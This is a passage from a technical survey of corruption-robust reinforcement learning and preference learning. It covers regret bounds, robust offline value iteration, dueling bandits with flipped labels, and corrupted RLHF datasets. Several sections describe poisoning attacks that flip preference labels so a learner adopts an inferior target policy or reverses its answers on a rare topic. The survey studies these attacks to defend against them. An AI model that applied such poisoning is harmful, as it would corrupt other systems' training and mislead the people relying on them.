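The three rows count corruption somewhat differently. In the first, an episode with one slightly altered reward counts as much as one in which everything is false. The third uses the largest change the adversary makes to the right-hand side of the Bellman equation in any state, so it covers false rewards and transitions together.

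### Arbitrary rewards with few false transitions

All three bounds become useless if the adversary alters the rewards in every episode. Jin and colleagues avoid this by measuring regret on the rewards and transitions the learner actually encounters. Their bound is √T + Cₚ, however much the rewards change. The bound assumes finitely many states and actions and an adversary that fixes all its choices in advance. Since regret on the true MDP differs from this regret by at most a multiple of Cₚ + Cᵣ, their result also implies the √T + C bound.

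The algorithm is in the same family as follow-the-regularized-leader. It estimates the loss in a state by dividing the observed loss by an upper bound on the probability of reaching that state, which it computes from estimated transitions. False transitions can make this bound too low. If the bound is 1% but the adversary sends the learner to the state in half of the episodes, the learner overestimates the state's loss by a factor of about fifty and may abandon a good policy that passes through that state.

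To compensate, the algorithm subtracts a bonus from the estimated losses of states that seem hard to reach. The ideal bonus would match the corruption in each episode, but the learner cannot observe this corruption. The algorithm therefore grants the largest bonus it could need, but only for as many episodes as an adversary with a total budget Cₚ could fully corrupt. The learner must know Cₚ to do this, unless it uses a further procedure that runs several copies of the algorithm.

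Corruption can again multiply √T in the regret when the learner must also respect constraints, such as a spending cap. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) studies bandits in this setting, with C measuring only changes to the constraints. When the learner observes constraint violations only for the arm it pulls, total violation is of order √T + C, but regret is of order √T + C√T. The paper also reports an earlier method for constrained MDPs that achieves √T + C for both, but that method's C includes changes to the rewards.

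### Large state spaces

Bounds that contain S are of little use when a state is a camera image or a page of text. The learner instead fits a function, such as a neural network, that predicts the value of any state and action. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits and Markov Decision Processes* extends uncertainty weighting to this case. In each episode, the learner works backwards from the last step. For every past visit, it adds the observed reward to the estimated value of the next state. It then fits a function to these sums by regression, giving less weight to visits to unfamiliar states and actions. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to the fitted function and uses the result to estimate next-state values when it repeats the regression for the step before.

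When the learner has no features, Ye and colleagues treat a new state-action pair as unfamiliar if two functions can agree closely on all past data and still disagree about that pair. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every item is unfamiliar in this sense. For linear functions of d features, it is about d.

The regret is at most of order

√(T·H·D·ln N) + C·D,

where D is the sum of the eluder dimensions over the H steps and N is roughly the number of distinct functions the learner has to consider. This was the first additive bound for MDPs with general function classes. It holds against a strong adversary, but the learner needs an upper limit on C. Against a weak adversary, COBE removes this requirement.

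In a linear MDP, where rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in d features, the bound is √(TH²d³) + CHd. With d = 10, H = 10 and a million episodes, the first term is about 316,000, and each unit of corruption adds 100. An earlier algorithm by Wei and colleagues covers a wider range of function classes, but its regret is of order √((1 + C)T), so corruption again multiplies the √T term.

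### Robust regression on a fixed dataset

An offline learner cannot use methods that check a doubtful action by trying it again. It has N records of the form (state, action, reward, next state), and the adversary has altered a fraction ε of them. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies an MDP that is linear in d known features, under strong contamination, where the adversary sees the honest records before altering any.

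Ordinary regression fails here because one extreme reward can move the fit by any amount. Suppose 990 of 1,000 ratings are 0.5 and the adversary reports the other ten as one million. The average is then about 10,000. If the learner drops the highest and lowest 1% of ratings before averaging, it gets 0.5. Robust regression provides similar protection when there are features, and Zhang and colleagues build it into value iteration.

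1. Split the dataset at random into H parts, one for each step of the episode.
2. Begin with the last step, after which no further reward follows.
3. For each record in that step's part, add the reward to the estimated value of the next state.
4. Fit weights to these sums by robust regression on the features of the state and action.
5. Subtract a penalty for uncertainty if the data cover some actions poorly, and limit the result to the possible range.
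6. In every state, choose the action with the highest result and use that as the state's value. Move one step earlier and return to step 3.

How well this works depends on coverage. Let ξ be the share of the data in the feature direction that the records cover least. If each state-action pair has its own feature, ξ is the share of records for the rarest pair. When ξ is above zero, the algorithm needs no penalty, and its error is the sum of a random-noise term that shrinks as 1/√N and a term of order H³ε/ξ that does not shrink with N. The algorithm does not need ε or ξ as inputs, provided the regression method doesn't.

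### An error that more data cannot remove

Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid such an error floor, because an adversary can force an error of order dHε on any learner, even one that chose the distribution of states and actions in the dataset. The proof for a finite MDP, where d = SA, uses the rarest state-action pair, which makes up at most 1/(SA) of the records. By concentrating all its corruption on this pair, the adversary can shift the pair's average reward by SAε. If another action has a true reward halfway between the uncorrupted and shifted averages, the learner cannot tell which of the two actions is better.

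For example, suppose there are 50 state-action pairs with the same number of records each, rewards are 0 or 1, and the adversary alters one record in a thousand. The table is for a true average reward near 0.5.

| Records N | Records for one pair | Typical random error | Altered records | Shift in the pair's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.035 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.0035 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
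| 100,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.00035 | 100,000 | 0.05 |

With more data the random error almost vanishes, but the adversary's budget grows in proportion, so the shift stays the same. The learner may therefore choose an action that is worse by 0.025. If it faces the same choice at each of ten steps, it loses 0.25 per episode, and ten times as many altered records would raise the loss to 2.5 out of a possible 10.

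The factor d arises in this type of problem because an offline learner has to estimate many averages from one dataset, and the adversary can direct the whole budget at one of them. Robust methods for estimating a single average have errors that do not grow with the dimension. The lower bound holds even if the adversary alters only rewards and does not see the honest records. Once d reaches about 1/ε, there is no useful guarantee.

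When coverage is as even as possible (ξ is about 1/d), the floor in the upper bound is H³dε. This matches the lower bound's dependence on d and ε but is larger by a factor of H².

### Pessimism

Few real datasets cover every option. A hospital's records may contain thousands of patients on one dose and almost none on another. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 patients recovered on dose A and 3 of 4 patients recovered on dose B. A learner that compares averages would choose B. A pessimistic learner first subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each average. With a margin of 1/√n, where n is the number of patients on the dose, A scores 0.59 and B scores 0.25, so this learner chooses A.

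*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes pessimism as the opposite of optimism, because it keeps the learner close to its existing data. An online learner that overestimates an action will try it and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot test its estimate this way. *A Tutorial* (2025) explains that learners tend to overestimate actions with few records, and that the pessimism penalty counteracts this. With pessimism, the data only needs to cover one good policy instead of all policies.

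With corrupted data, the penalty also has to allow for what the adversary might have done. Zhang and colleagues use a penalty that, for a finite MDP, is about H√(ε/ν) for a pair that makes up a share ν of the records. They express coverage as a ratio, here called ρ, of how often the policy of interest visits a pair to how often the pair occurs in the data, at the pair where this is largest. If the policy takes an action in 20% of its steps and the data include it in 1% of records, ρ is at least 20. The learner's policy is then worse than the policy of interest by at most a term that shrinks with N, plus a floor of order

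H²d√(ρε).

This holds for every policy that the data cover, so the learner does nearly as well as the best of them. But the floor is proportional to √ε rather than ε. If ε is 0.0001, √ε is 0.01, a hundred times larger. A penalty from earlier work on online learning is proportional to ε and is tighter on well-covered data. In a simulation with a million records, 1% of them corrupt, the earlier penalty grew rapidly as one feature direction became rare, while the new penalty stayed moderate. Zhang and colleagues note that neither penalty is tight.

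### Why poor coverage magnifies a small ε

A two-armed example shows the effect of coverage. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 records with rewards of 0 or 1, and an adversary changes 1,000 of the records (ε = 1%), all from arm 1.

| Share of records for arm 1 | Records for arm 1 | Largest shift in its average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.00 |

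If an adversary can corrupt a fraction ε of a fixed dataset, it can concentrate on one arm and corrupt up to a fraction ε/p of that arm's records, where p is the arm's share of the data. Corrupting 1% of the data therefore has little effect when coverage is even, but it can make an arm's records worthless when that arm accounts for only 1% of the data.

The 2% case also shows why an offline learner has to know ε. Suppose arm 1 averages 0.75 in the data and arm 2 averages 0.5. There are two possible explanations.

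- The data are clean, and arm 1 is better by 0.25.
- Arm 1 really gives 0.25. Of its 2,000 records, 500 honestly showed a reward of 1, and the adversary changed 1,000 others from 0 to 1.

The dataset is the same in both cases. A learner whose error vanishes on clean data must choose arm 1, so it loses 0.25 per round if the second explanation is true. It does so even though 98% of the records concern arm 2, the better arm in that case. A pessimistic learner that allows for ε = 1% subtracts 0.5 from its reward estimate for arm 1 and about 0.01 from its estimate for arm 2. It therefore chooses arm 2 and loses 0.25 per round if the data were clean. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that the loss can reach 0.5 for any ε up to one half.

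An online learner could resolve this by pulling each arm half of the time, which would reduce the possible shift to about 0.02. Zhang and colleagues cite an online method that handles an unknown ε in a similar way, but it relies on an exploration policy that already covers what a good policy needs. The previous section's limit on unknown C still applies to regret. It doesn't apply to this method, which only has to find a good policy and isn't penalized for reward lost while exploring.

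### Later work

Zhang and colleagues analyze linear MDPs. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) extends the offline theory to general function classes. Mandal and colleagues, who use corruption-robust offline learning for preference data, report that the 2023 paper does this with uncertainty weighting, which Ye and colleagues applied in the online setting.

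*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies a learner that updates its value estimates from a single continuing stream of experience. An adversary corrupts a fraction of the rewards, and the uncorrupted rewards may be heavy-tailed. The learner's error is that of ordinary Q-learning on clean data plus a term proportional to the corrupted fraction, and the paper proves that no method can avoid this term. The result covers corrupted rewards but not corrupted transitions, and the paper leaves function approximation to future work.

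*Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Mitra, 2025) uses function approximation, but only with linear functions and for the simpler task of estimating the value of a given policy. Consecutive rewards in Markovian data are correlated, so a run of unusual but uncorrupted rewards can look much like an attack.

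## Flipped preference labels when the learner chooses the comparisons

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options, a and b, in each round and sees only which of them the labeler preferred. With a⋆ as the best option available, its regret in that round is

2r(a⋆) − r(a) − r(b).

This is zero only when both options are the best one, but the learner learns nothing from comparing an option with itself. Some researchers use a more lenient measure, weak regret, which counts only the better of the two options. As before, C is the number of labels the adversary flips.

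### A finite list of options

With K options and no features, the theory does not need rewards and can start from the probability that each option beats each of the others. Preferences may form a cycle, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, so researchers often assume that one option, the Condorcet winner, beats every other with probability above one half. The gap Δᵢ of option i is the winner's probability of beating i minus one half.

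Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil brought corruption into this setting in 2021. As Di and colleagues describe it, their adversary sees the outcomes of all possible comparisons in a round and alters some of them before the learner picks a pair, so it is a weak adversary. The learner does not need to know C. Its regret is of order

K²C/Δ + Σ K²/Δᵢ²,

where Δ is the smallest gap. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022), by Saha and Gaillard, improves this to C + Σ 1/Δᵢ + √K. With ten options, nine gaps of 0.1 and 100 flips, the earlier bound comes to 190,000 and the later one to about 190, both without constants and logarithms.

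The improvement comes from the analysis of Tsallis-INF, the follow-the-regularized-leader algorithm from the section on bandits. That analysis applies whenever regret is at least the sum of the gaps of the options played, minus a term of order C. Saha and Gaillard show that dueling bandits with a Condorcet winner and corrupted labels meet this condition.

Neither result helps when the options are, say, all the answers a chatbot might give, because the learner would have to try each one. Both also assume the adversary acts before it knows which pair the learner chooses.

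### Weighting comparisons by uncertainty

Di and colleagues instead describe each option by d features. The reward of option a in context x is ⟨θ⋆, φ(x, a)⟩, where the feature vector φ(x, a) has length at most 1 and the unknown weight vector θ⋆ has length at most B. They presented RCDB (robust contextual dueling bandit), their algorithm for strong adversaries, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. It applies the uncertainty weighting of He and colleagues to preference labels. Each round goes as follows.

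1. Fit θ to all past labels by solving Σᵢ wᵢ(oᵢ − σ(⟨φᵢ, θ⟩))φᵢ = λθ. Here φᵢ is the difference between the feature vectors of the two options in round i, oᵢ is the observed label, wᵢ is its weight and λ is the penalty on large θ.
2. Among all pairs, choose the one with the highest value of ⟨φ(x, a) + φ(x, b), θ⟩ + β·u(a, b), where u(a, b) measures the uncertainty about the difference between the two options.
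3. Receive the label, which the adversary may have flipped.
4. Give the label the weight w = min{1, α/u(a, b)}.

The uncertainty is u = √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where φ is the difference vector of the pair and Σ = λI + κ·Σᵢ wᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ. This is the formula from the linear case, except that κ multiplies the contribution of each past comparison. The factor κ measures how informative a label is, in the worst case, about the difference in reward.

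A flip changes one bracket in step 1 by exactly 1. As in the linear case, the weights ensure that C flips move the estimate by at most αC, so the confidence radius is

β = √λ·B + αC + √(d·log((1 + 2T/λ)/δ)/κ).

The three terms account for the penalty, the flips and the randomness of uncorrupted labels. Di and colleagues set λ = 1/B² and α = √d/(C√κ). The flip term is then √(d/κ), which is no larger than the randomness term.

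For example, with d = 10, B = 1 and C = 100, α is about 0.1. If a pair's difference vector has length 1 and points in a direction the learner has never tested, its label gets about a tenth of full weight. Labels in that direction reach full weight after the equivalent of about 1,000 full labels.

The rule for choosing the pair guarantees that the regret in a round is at most 2β·u(a, b). Pairing the best option a⋆ with either a or b was also possible, and both of those pairs had a score no higher than the chosen one. Adding the two inequalities shows that if a⋆ were much better than a and b, then the learner must still be very uncertain about how a and b compare. A costly round is thus also an informative one. The proof then sums the uncertainties over all rounds as in the linear case. Rounds with full weight contribute d√T/κ, and the others contribute dC/κ, so the regret is at most of order

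(d√T + dC)/κ.

If K options have nothing in common, d equals K, and the corruption term is K times larger than the one in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, not counting the factor 1/κ. The difference comes from the strong adversary.

### The matching lower bound

Di and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this rate for link functions in general. For the corruption term, they adapt the argument of Bogunovic and colleagues for linear bandits, in which the adversary hides which of d options is the good one. Here the good option has reward 1/4, the rest have reward 0, and the link is linear, σ(z) = 1/2 + z. Without corruption, the good option would win three quarters of its comparisons, but the adversary replaces their labels with fair coin tosses. Each round involves two options, so after Cd/4 rounds at least half of the options have appeared in fewer than C comparisons, and any of these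 could be the good one. With ten options and C = 100, Cd/4 is 250 rounds.

To make the lower bound depend on κ, Di and colleagues multiply all rewards by 1/κ and flatten the link by the same factor. The probability of each label stays the same, so the learner makes the same choices and its regret is 1/κ times as large. The flattened link has slope κ everywhere in its range, but the sigmoid is much steeper in the middle than at the ends, so this argument does not rule out a better bound for the sigmoid.

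When C is unknown, RCDB needs a preset tolerance, because the impossibility result for strong adversaries also applies here. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) finds a similar trade-off for dueling bandit gradient descent, which compares its current option with a random nearby option and moves towards the nearby one if it wins. The designer does not need to know the amount of corruption, but must choose a parameter a between 0 and 1/4 that sets the distance between the two options. On some problems the regret is at least of order T^(1−a), even if nobody corrupts a label. For a million rounds, T^(1−a) is about 32,000 when a = 1/4 and larger for smaller a, while √T is 1,000.

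### What κ costs

For the sigmoid, reward differences can be as large as 2B, and the smallest slope is

κ = 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)).

The value of 1/κ is about 9.5 at B = 1 and about 405 at B = 3. At B = 3, honest labelers prefer the better of two options 99.75% of the time when their rewards differ by 6. If an adversary flips 2% of the labels, all of which had favored the better option, that option's share falls to 97.75% and the estimated difference falls from 6 to 3.8. For two equally good options, flipping 2% of the labels in favor of one option moves the estimate only from 0 to 0.08.

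A learner that does well mostly compares good options with each other. The difference between their rewards is close to zero, and the slope of the sigmoid there is about 1/4. RCDB nevertheless treats every label as if the slope were κ. RCDB-S, Di and colleagues' variant for the sigmoid, estimates the slope separately for each comparison.

1. Compute an upper limit on the reward difference of the chosen pair, by adding the uncertainty margin to the size of the estimated difference.
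2. Take the slope of the sigmoid at this limit, or κ if that is larger. The true slope for this pair is at least as large.
3. Use this value instead of κ when adding the comparison to the matrix that determines the exploration bonus.

If the upper limit is 0.5, the slope is 0.235, nearly a hundred times κ at B = 3. The regret is at most of order

dB^1.5·√T + dBC/κ + d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ).

The first term no longer contains κ. The last term still contains κ because the learner compares options that differ widely early on. The corruption term does too, because a strong adversary sees each pair and can save its flips for comparisons where the sigmoid is flat.

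The next table gives the terms for ten features, a million rounds and 100 flips, without constants and logarithms.

| B | 1/κ | RCDB, d√T/κ | RCDB, dC/κ | RCDB-S, first term | RCDB-S, corruption term | RCDB-S, last term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 95,000 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 57 | 566,000 | 57,000 | 28,000 | 113,000 | 1.3 million |
| 3 | 405 | 4.1 million | 405,000 | 52,000 | 1.2 million | 149 million |

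At B = 1, RCDB-S has a much better guarantee than RCDB. At B = 3, the last term of its bound alone exceeds 12 million, the most any learner could lose in a million rounds, and the bound drops below RCDB's only after about 1.4 billion rounds. Its corruption term is also B times larger than RCDB's, however long the run. RCDB-S therefore improves the guarantee for long runs with few flips. The last term of its bound does not grow with T, and Di and colleagues omit it when they state the bound in their introduction and conclusion.

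### Simulations with four attacks

Di and colleagues tested RCDB with five features, 32 options and a sigmoid link. The true weight vector had length 2. They averaged the regret over ten runs of 2,000 rounds each. The adversary could flip 45 labels, about √T, in one of four ways.

- It flips the first 45 labels.
- It flips labels at random until it has used up its budget.
- It flips only labels that favor the truly better option and leaves alone those that are already wrong by chance.
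- It picks an inferior option and makes it win every comparison it appears in.

RCDB had lower regret than three earlier dueling bandit algorithms under all four attacks. One of them, MaxPairUCB, chooses pairs by the same rule but weights all labels equally, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the weights. The third attack was especially harmful because the learner at first received only wrong labels. The fourth attack most easily misled CoLSTIM, which had come closest to RCDB under the first two. In another experiment, the adversary flipped the first 20 to 200 labels, and regret grew in proportion to the number flipped, as the theory predicts.

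The comparison was fair to the earlier algorithms in one respect, because Di and colleagues tuned those algorithms' parameters separately for each attack but set RCDB's from C alone. However, RCDB was given the value of C. The runs were also too short to test the regret bound, which is about 25,000 here, ignoring constants, while the largest possible regret was 16,000. They did not simulate RCDB-S.

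RCDB also needs features that make the reward linear, and it has to search all pairs of options in every round, which is about a thousand pairs for 32 options. An exhaustive search over a language model's possible answers is infeasible, and Di and colleagues assume that some other procedure finds the best pair. They leave nonlinear rewards, such as those that a neural network computes, to future work.

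### Comparing whole trajectories

In an MDP, a person can compare two trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) extends uncertainty weighting to this case. In each of T episodes, the learner follows a policy, and a labeler compares the resulting trajectory once with a fixed reference trajectory. A strong adversary may flip up to C labels in total. A trajectory's reward is linear in its features summed over steps.

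Their learner also has a different aim. It maximizes the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst fraction q of trajectories. With q = 0.1, for example, a policy's score is its average over the worst tenth of its outcomes. If the transition probabilities are known, regret in this score is at most of order

(d/κ)·√(T/q) + dC/(κq).

At q = 1, the score is the ordinary expected reward and the bound has the same form as RCDB's. At q = 0.1, the first term is about 3 times larger and the corruption term is 10 times larger. CVaR can be written as a weighted average in which each trajectory's weight is at most 1/q and the weights average 1. An adversary can aim its flips at the trajectories with weight 1/q, so the corruption term grows by a factor of 1/q. Non-adversarial errors are spread over all trajectories, so the first term grows by only 1/√q because the weights average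 1.

If the learner must also estimate the transition probabilities from uncorrupted observations, the regret rises by a term of order (H/q)·(SA + S√(AT)). CVaR also magnifies small errors in these estimates. If a policy earns 0 with probability p ≤ q and 1 otherwise, its CVaR is 1 − p/q, so with q = 0.1 an error of 0.01 in p changes the CVaR by 0.1.

Ni and Lai simulated a small MDP with two steps, nine possible first actions and four outcomes, using q = 0.2, 6,000 episodes, 20 flips and attacks like the four above. With known transitions, the weighted version's average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, depending on the attack. A version that gave all labels full weight and widened its confidence region to allow for the flips averaged between 5,367 and 5,505. With unknown transitions, the averages were about 3,600 for the weighted version and 6,000 for the other. The weighted version had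 lower regret in all ten paired trials under each attack.

A learner that did not account for corruption sometimes had lower regret than the robust ones. Its confidence region was smaller, so it explored less. But with known transitions and 80 flips, the true reward weights fell outside that region at some point in every trial, so its guarantee no longer held. That failure does not necessarily lead to higher regret within 6,000 episodes.

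### Attacking and defending repeated comparisons

Ni and Lai allow one label per trajectory. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues study the preference-to-reward interface (P2R), which can request many. P2R infers numerical rewards from comparisons and supplies them to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. For each new trajectory, it checks whether the reward functions that fit the past data nearly agree. If they do, it uses their value. Otherwise it asks people to compare the trajectory with a fixed reference m times and converts the share of wins into a reward through the link function.

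The attacker wants the learner to adopt a particular inferior policy. It leaves the labels unchanged for every trajectory that this target policy can produce, and replaces the labels of all other trajectories with random ones, drawn as if the trajectory had a reward of zero. This makes the target policy look best as long as it has some real value, since a worthless target would look no better than the alternatives.

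Yang and colleagues tried this on an 11 × 11 grid where moving right earns 0.8 and moving down earns 0.2. The learner normally moves right. The attacker wanted it to move down everywhere, and the reference was also a move down. Honest labelers prefer right to the reference 65% of the time. The attacker reduced this to 45%, and the learner learned to move down. The number of altered trajectories grew more slowly than the number of trajectories the learner tried, because P2R collects fewer and fewer comparisons as it learns. The attack has to change a larger share of the labels people actually gave, about a fifth of those comparing a move right with the reference.

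The R-P2R defense assumes that the attacker can flip at most b of the m labels for each trajectory. It averages the labels, then raises the average by a fraction b/(b + m) of its distance from 1. With m = 100 and b = 10, if the attacker lowers the share of wins from 0.73 to 0.63, the correction raises it to 0.66. Without an attack, the correction raises 0.73 to 0.75.

The correction makes up for only part of the damage, so the guarantee depends mostly on repetition. The number m must be large enough that b flips hardly affect the average. When b is small enough, the required m is the same as without an attacker. Otherwise it grows in proportion to b.

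The theorem covers very little corruption in the grid experiment. With the values that Yang and colleagues report, m is about 8 trillion comparisons per trajectory and b is about 1.4 million flips, fewer than two in ten million. Even with a larger m, the theorem allows at most about six flips per ten million labels in this setting, while their own attack needs to flip about one in five. The learner chose the best action in 97.72% of 25 million trajectories, both when the defense was under attack and when plain P2R was not, but an attacker this weak would hardly have affected plain P2R either.

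## Fixed preference datasets with a corrupted fraction

Developers who train a language model on preferences usually collect all the comparisons before fitting the model. If an adversary has altered a fraction ε of them, the learner cannot collect the doubtful ones again. As with numerical rewards, corruption causes an error that more data does not remove, and the learner has to be pessimistic about options that the data cover poorly. Coverage here concerns pairs of options, because the labels give information only about differences in reward.

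### 600 flips on a rare topic

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, 1,000 of them about the dose of an uncommon drug. Labelers compare a cautious answer (A) with a confident one (B) and prefer A in 730 of the 1,000 cases. An adversary that has inspected the data flips 600 of those 730 labels. This alters only 0.6% of the dataset, but the labels now favor B in 870 of the 1,000 cases. The estimated difference in reward changes from 0.99 in A's favor to 1.90 in B's favor. Flipping 231 labels would have been enough to put B ahead.

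No learner that has to allow for 0.6% corruption can recover A's lead from these labels, because the dataset would look the same if nobody had tampered with it and 87% of honest labels favored B. Only information from outside the labels, such as who supplied each one, could distinguish the two cases. If the 600 flips were spread at random across the dataset, about six would land on the topic, and A would still win about 727 comparisons.

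The average loss is small, however. If one prompt in a hundred concerns the drug, a model that always gives answer B to those prompts loses 0.99 on each of them, but only 0.0099 on average over all prompts. A guarantee about average reward can therefore hold for a model that gives the worse answer to every question about the drug.

### Estimating rewards from altered comparisons

Mandal and colleagues describe their AISTATS 2025 method as the first with proven guarantees for corrupted offline preference data. Each record compares two trajectories of H steps in a linear MDP with d features, and the adversary may rewrite both the trajectories and the labels. Comparing two answers to one prompt is the case H = 1.

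The method first estimates the rewards, as follows.

1. Split the dataset at random into three parts.
2. From the first part, estimate how much the difference vectors of the pairs vary in each direction, with a method that tolerates outliers.
3. Rescale the difference vectors in the second part so that they vary equally in all directions, and discard those that still stand out.
4. Starting from equal rewards for all options, compute how probable each label is under the current rewards. Set aside the fraction ε of records with the least probable labels.
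5. Refit the rewards to the remaining records by maximum likelihood. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the likelihood improves by less than ε².

Steps 2 and 3 deal with falsified trajectories, because a single extreme difference vector could otherwise dominate the fit. Steps 4 and 5 deal with false labels. They may not find the best subset of records, but Mandal and colleagues prove that the result is good enough for their guarantee.

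Trimming does not help with the rare topic. A model fit to the altered data gives B a probability of 0.87 on that topic, so the 130 honest labels that favor A are the least probable under the fit. Step 4 removes them before it removes any false labels. Trimming works when the altered records are a minority among the records they resemble.

Uniform coverage ensures this. It means that the comparisons cover every feature direction, and ξ again measures the coverage of the direction they cover least. The theorem requires ξ to be at least 5ε. If the drug topic has its own feature and its difference vectors have length 1, ξ is at most 0.01, while 5ε is 0.03, so the assumption excludes the example. It would allow at most 200 altered records, which would leave A ahead by 530 to 470. In this simple case, the adversary can alter at most a fifth of the records on any one topic.

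Under uniform coverage, the learner then runs the robust value iteration of Zhang and colleagues on the third part of the data, using the estimated rewards. The resulting policy is worse than the best one by at most order

(H³ + √(Hd)) · ε/ξ,

apart from a factor that grows slowly as ε shrinks (about 9 at ε = 1% and 21 at ε = 0.01%).

### Confidence sets and pessimistic policies

When the data leave some directions almost uncovered, the estimate can be far off in those directions. Mandal and colleagues then build a confidence set around it. The set contains all reward weights whose average log-likelihood per comparison is no more than

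6εH√d + (2d/N) · log(HN/δ)

below that of the estimate, where N is the number of records and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. With ten features, H = 1, N = 100,000, ε = 0.6% and δ = 0.05, the first term is 0.114 and the second 0.003. Corruption thus accounts for nearly all of the set's size, and collecting more data would hardly shrink it. In the drug example, switching from the fitted to the true rewards lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.008, so the confidence set contains rewards that favor A and others that favor B.

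The learner looks for the policy with the largest advantage over a reference policy under the least favorable rewards in the set. It needs a reference because comparisons do not determine the absolute level of rewards. When the set allows both rankings on a topic, the learner can limit its loss by staying close to the reference policy.

In a linear MDP, the value of the best policy is a convex function of the reward weights. The learner can therefore search for the least favorable weights by gradient descent and then compute a robust policy for them. This avoids searching over policies and rewards at the same time, which would be difficult.

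For this search, the learner needs the gradient of the best policy's value, but Zhang and colleagues' method returns only a policy and an estimate of its value. Mandal and colleagues therefore perturb the weights in random directions and compare the resulting values. The value estimates already have an error of order √ε, and dividing by a small perturbation magnifies it, so the final error is of order ε^(1/4). The search also requires many runs of the robust learner, about 100 billion according to the formula with H = 1, ten features and ε = 1%.

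To avoid this, they design another robust offline learner that also estimates the average features of its policy, which give an approximate gradient directly. This reduces the error to order √ε and the number of runs to about 1/ε, but it requires a different kind of coverage. The table gives the rate under each assumption, without logarithms and constants, and its last two columns show only the power of ε.

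| Coverage assumption | Bound on suboptimality | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: the data cover every direction, to at least ξ | (H³ + √(Hd))·ε/ξ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Relative condition number: in any direction, the target policy's features vary at most ρ times as much as the data | H²d√(ρε)/κ + H^(5/4)·d^(3/4)·(ρε)^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Generalized coverage ratio: reweighting the data reproduces the target policy's average features, with weights whose size ω limits | ωH²d^(3/2)·√ε/κ | 0.1 | 0.01 |

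Neither of the two weaker assumptions implies the other. Both allow the drug example, because a policy that encounters the topic as often as it appears in the data has a moderate ρ. A policy that encountered the topic in 20% of its steps would lose about 0.2 per step instead of 0.01, but its ρ would be about 20.

The bounds are more useful for showing how the error scales than for predicting its size. With H = 1, ten features and ε = 1%, the last bound is at least 12.6ω before constants, because κ is at most 1/4. Rewards in this setting span at most 6.3.

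### Several agents

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to settings where several agents act at once and each has its own reward, such as traffic. Every record contains two joint trajectories and one preference label per agent. The learner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy under which no agent gains by changing only its own behavior. The error measure is the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change.

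Unilateral coverage means that the data cover the equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent. The learner needs the deviations to check that no agent can do better by changing its behavior alone. Suppose that in equilibrium car 1 always yields to car 2 at a junction. To confirm that car 1 cannot do better, the learner needs records in which car 1 does not yield and car 2 drives as usual.

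The learner estimates each agent's rewards by trimmed likelihood, computes upper and lower bounds on their possible returns, and picks the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap. With n agents, the gap is of order nε/ξ under uniform coverage, apart from a similar slowly growing factor and one that grows exponentially with H. Under unilateral coverage, the gap is of order n√ε, and the learner also searches its confidence set for the rewards that make the gap largest. The direct gradient estimate used for a single agent has no counterpart for games, so Nika and colleagues use a rougher substitute, the difference in average features between the two policies that generated the data.

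Both algorithms must examine every joint policy, which is infeasible. A third algorithm aims for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which agents may coordinate through a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, and none would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. Its gap is still of order n√ε, plus a term that shrinks as the algorithm runs longer, and its running time is only slightly worse than polynomial. Nika and colleagues note that the known lower bounds are proportional to ε and apply under uniform coverage, so it is unclear whether weaker coverage makes an error of order √ε unavoidable.

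### When only labels can change

Developers often choose the prompts and generate the answers themselves, so an adversary may be able to change only the labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) studies strong contamination of the labels alone. It covers RLHF with a reward that is linear in known features, and DPO with a similarly simple class of policies.

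Both problems reduce to estimating the weights θ in the equation from the background section, Σᵢ (oᵢ − σ(⟨φᵢ, θ⟩))φᵢ = 0.

1. A flip changes one bracket by exactly 1. If no difference vector φᵢ is longer than 1, flipping an ε-fraction of the labels changes the average of the sum by at most ε.
2. Under uniform coverage, moving θ by some distance changes this average by at least about κξ times that distance.
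3. The flips therefore move the estimate by at most about ε/(κξ).

Ordinary maximum likelihood achieves this rate without trimming or knowing ε, because a label cannot take an extreme value. In the drug example, the formula gives 0.6/κ, which is at least 2.4, and the flips moved the estimate by 2.89. The true difference was only 0.99, so the bound correctly allows the ranking to reverse.

Without uniform coverage, the same calculation has to allow for flips concentrated in poorly covered directions, and the error grows with √ε instead of ε. For RLHF with a pessimistic policy, suboptimality is at most of order

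√(dρ) · (√ε + √(d/n))/κ,

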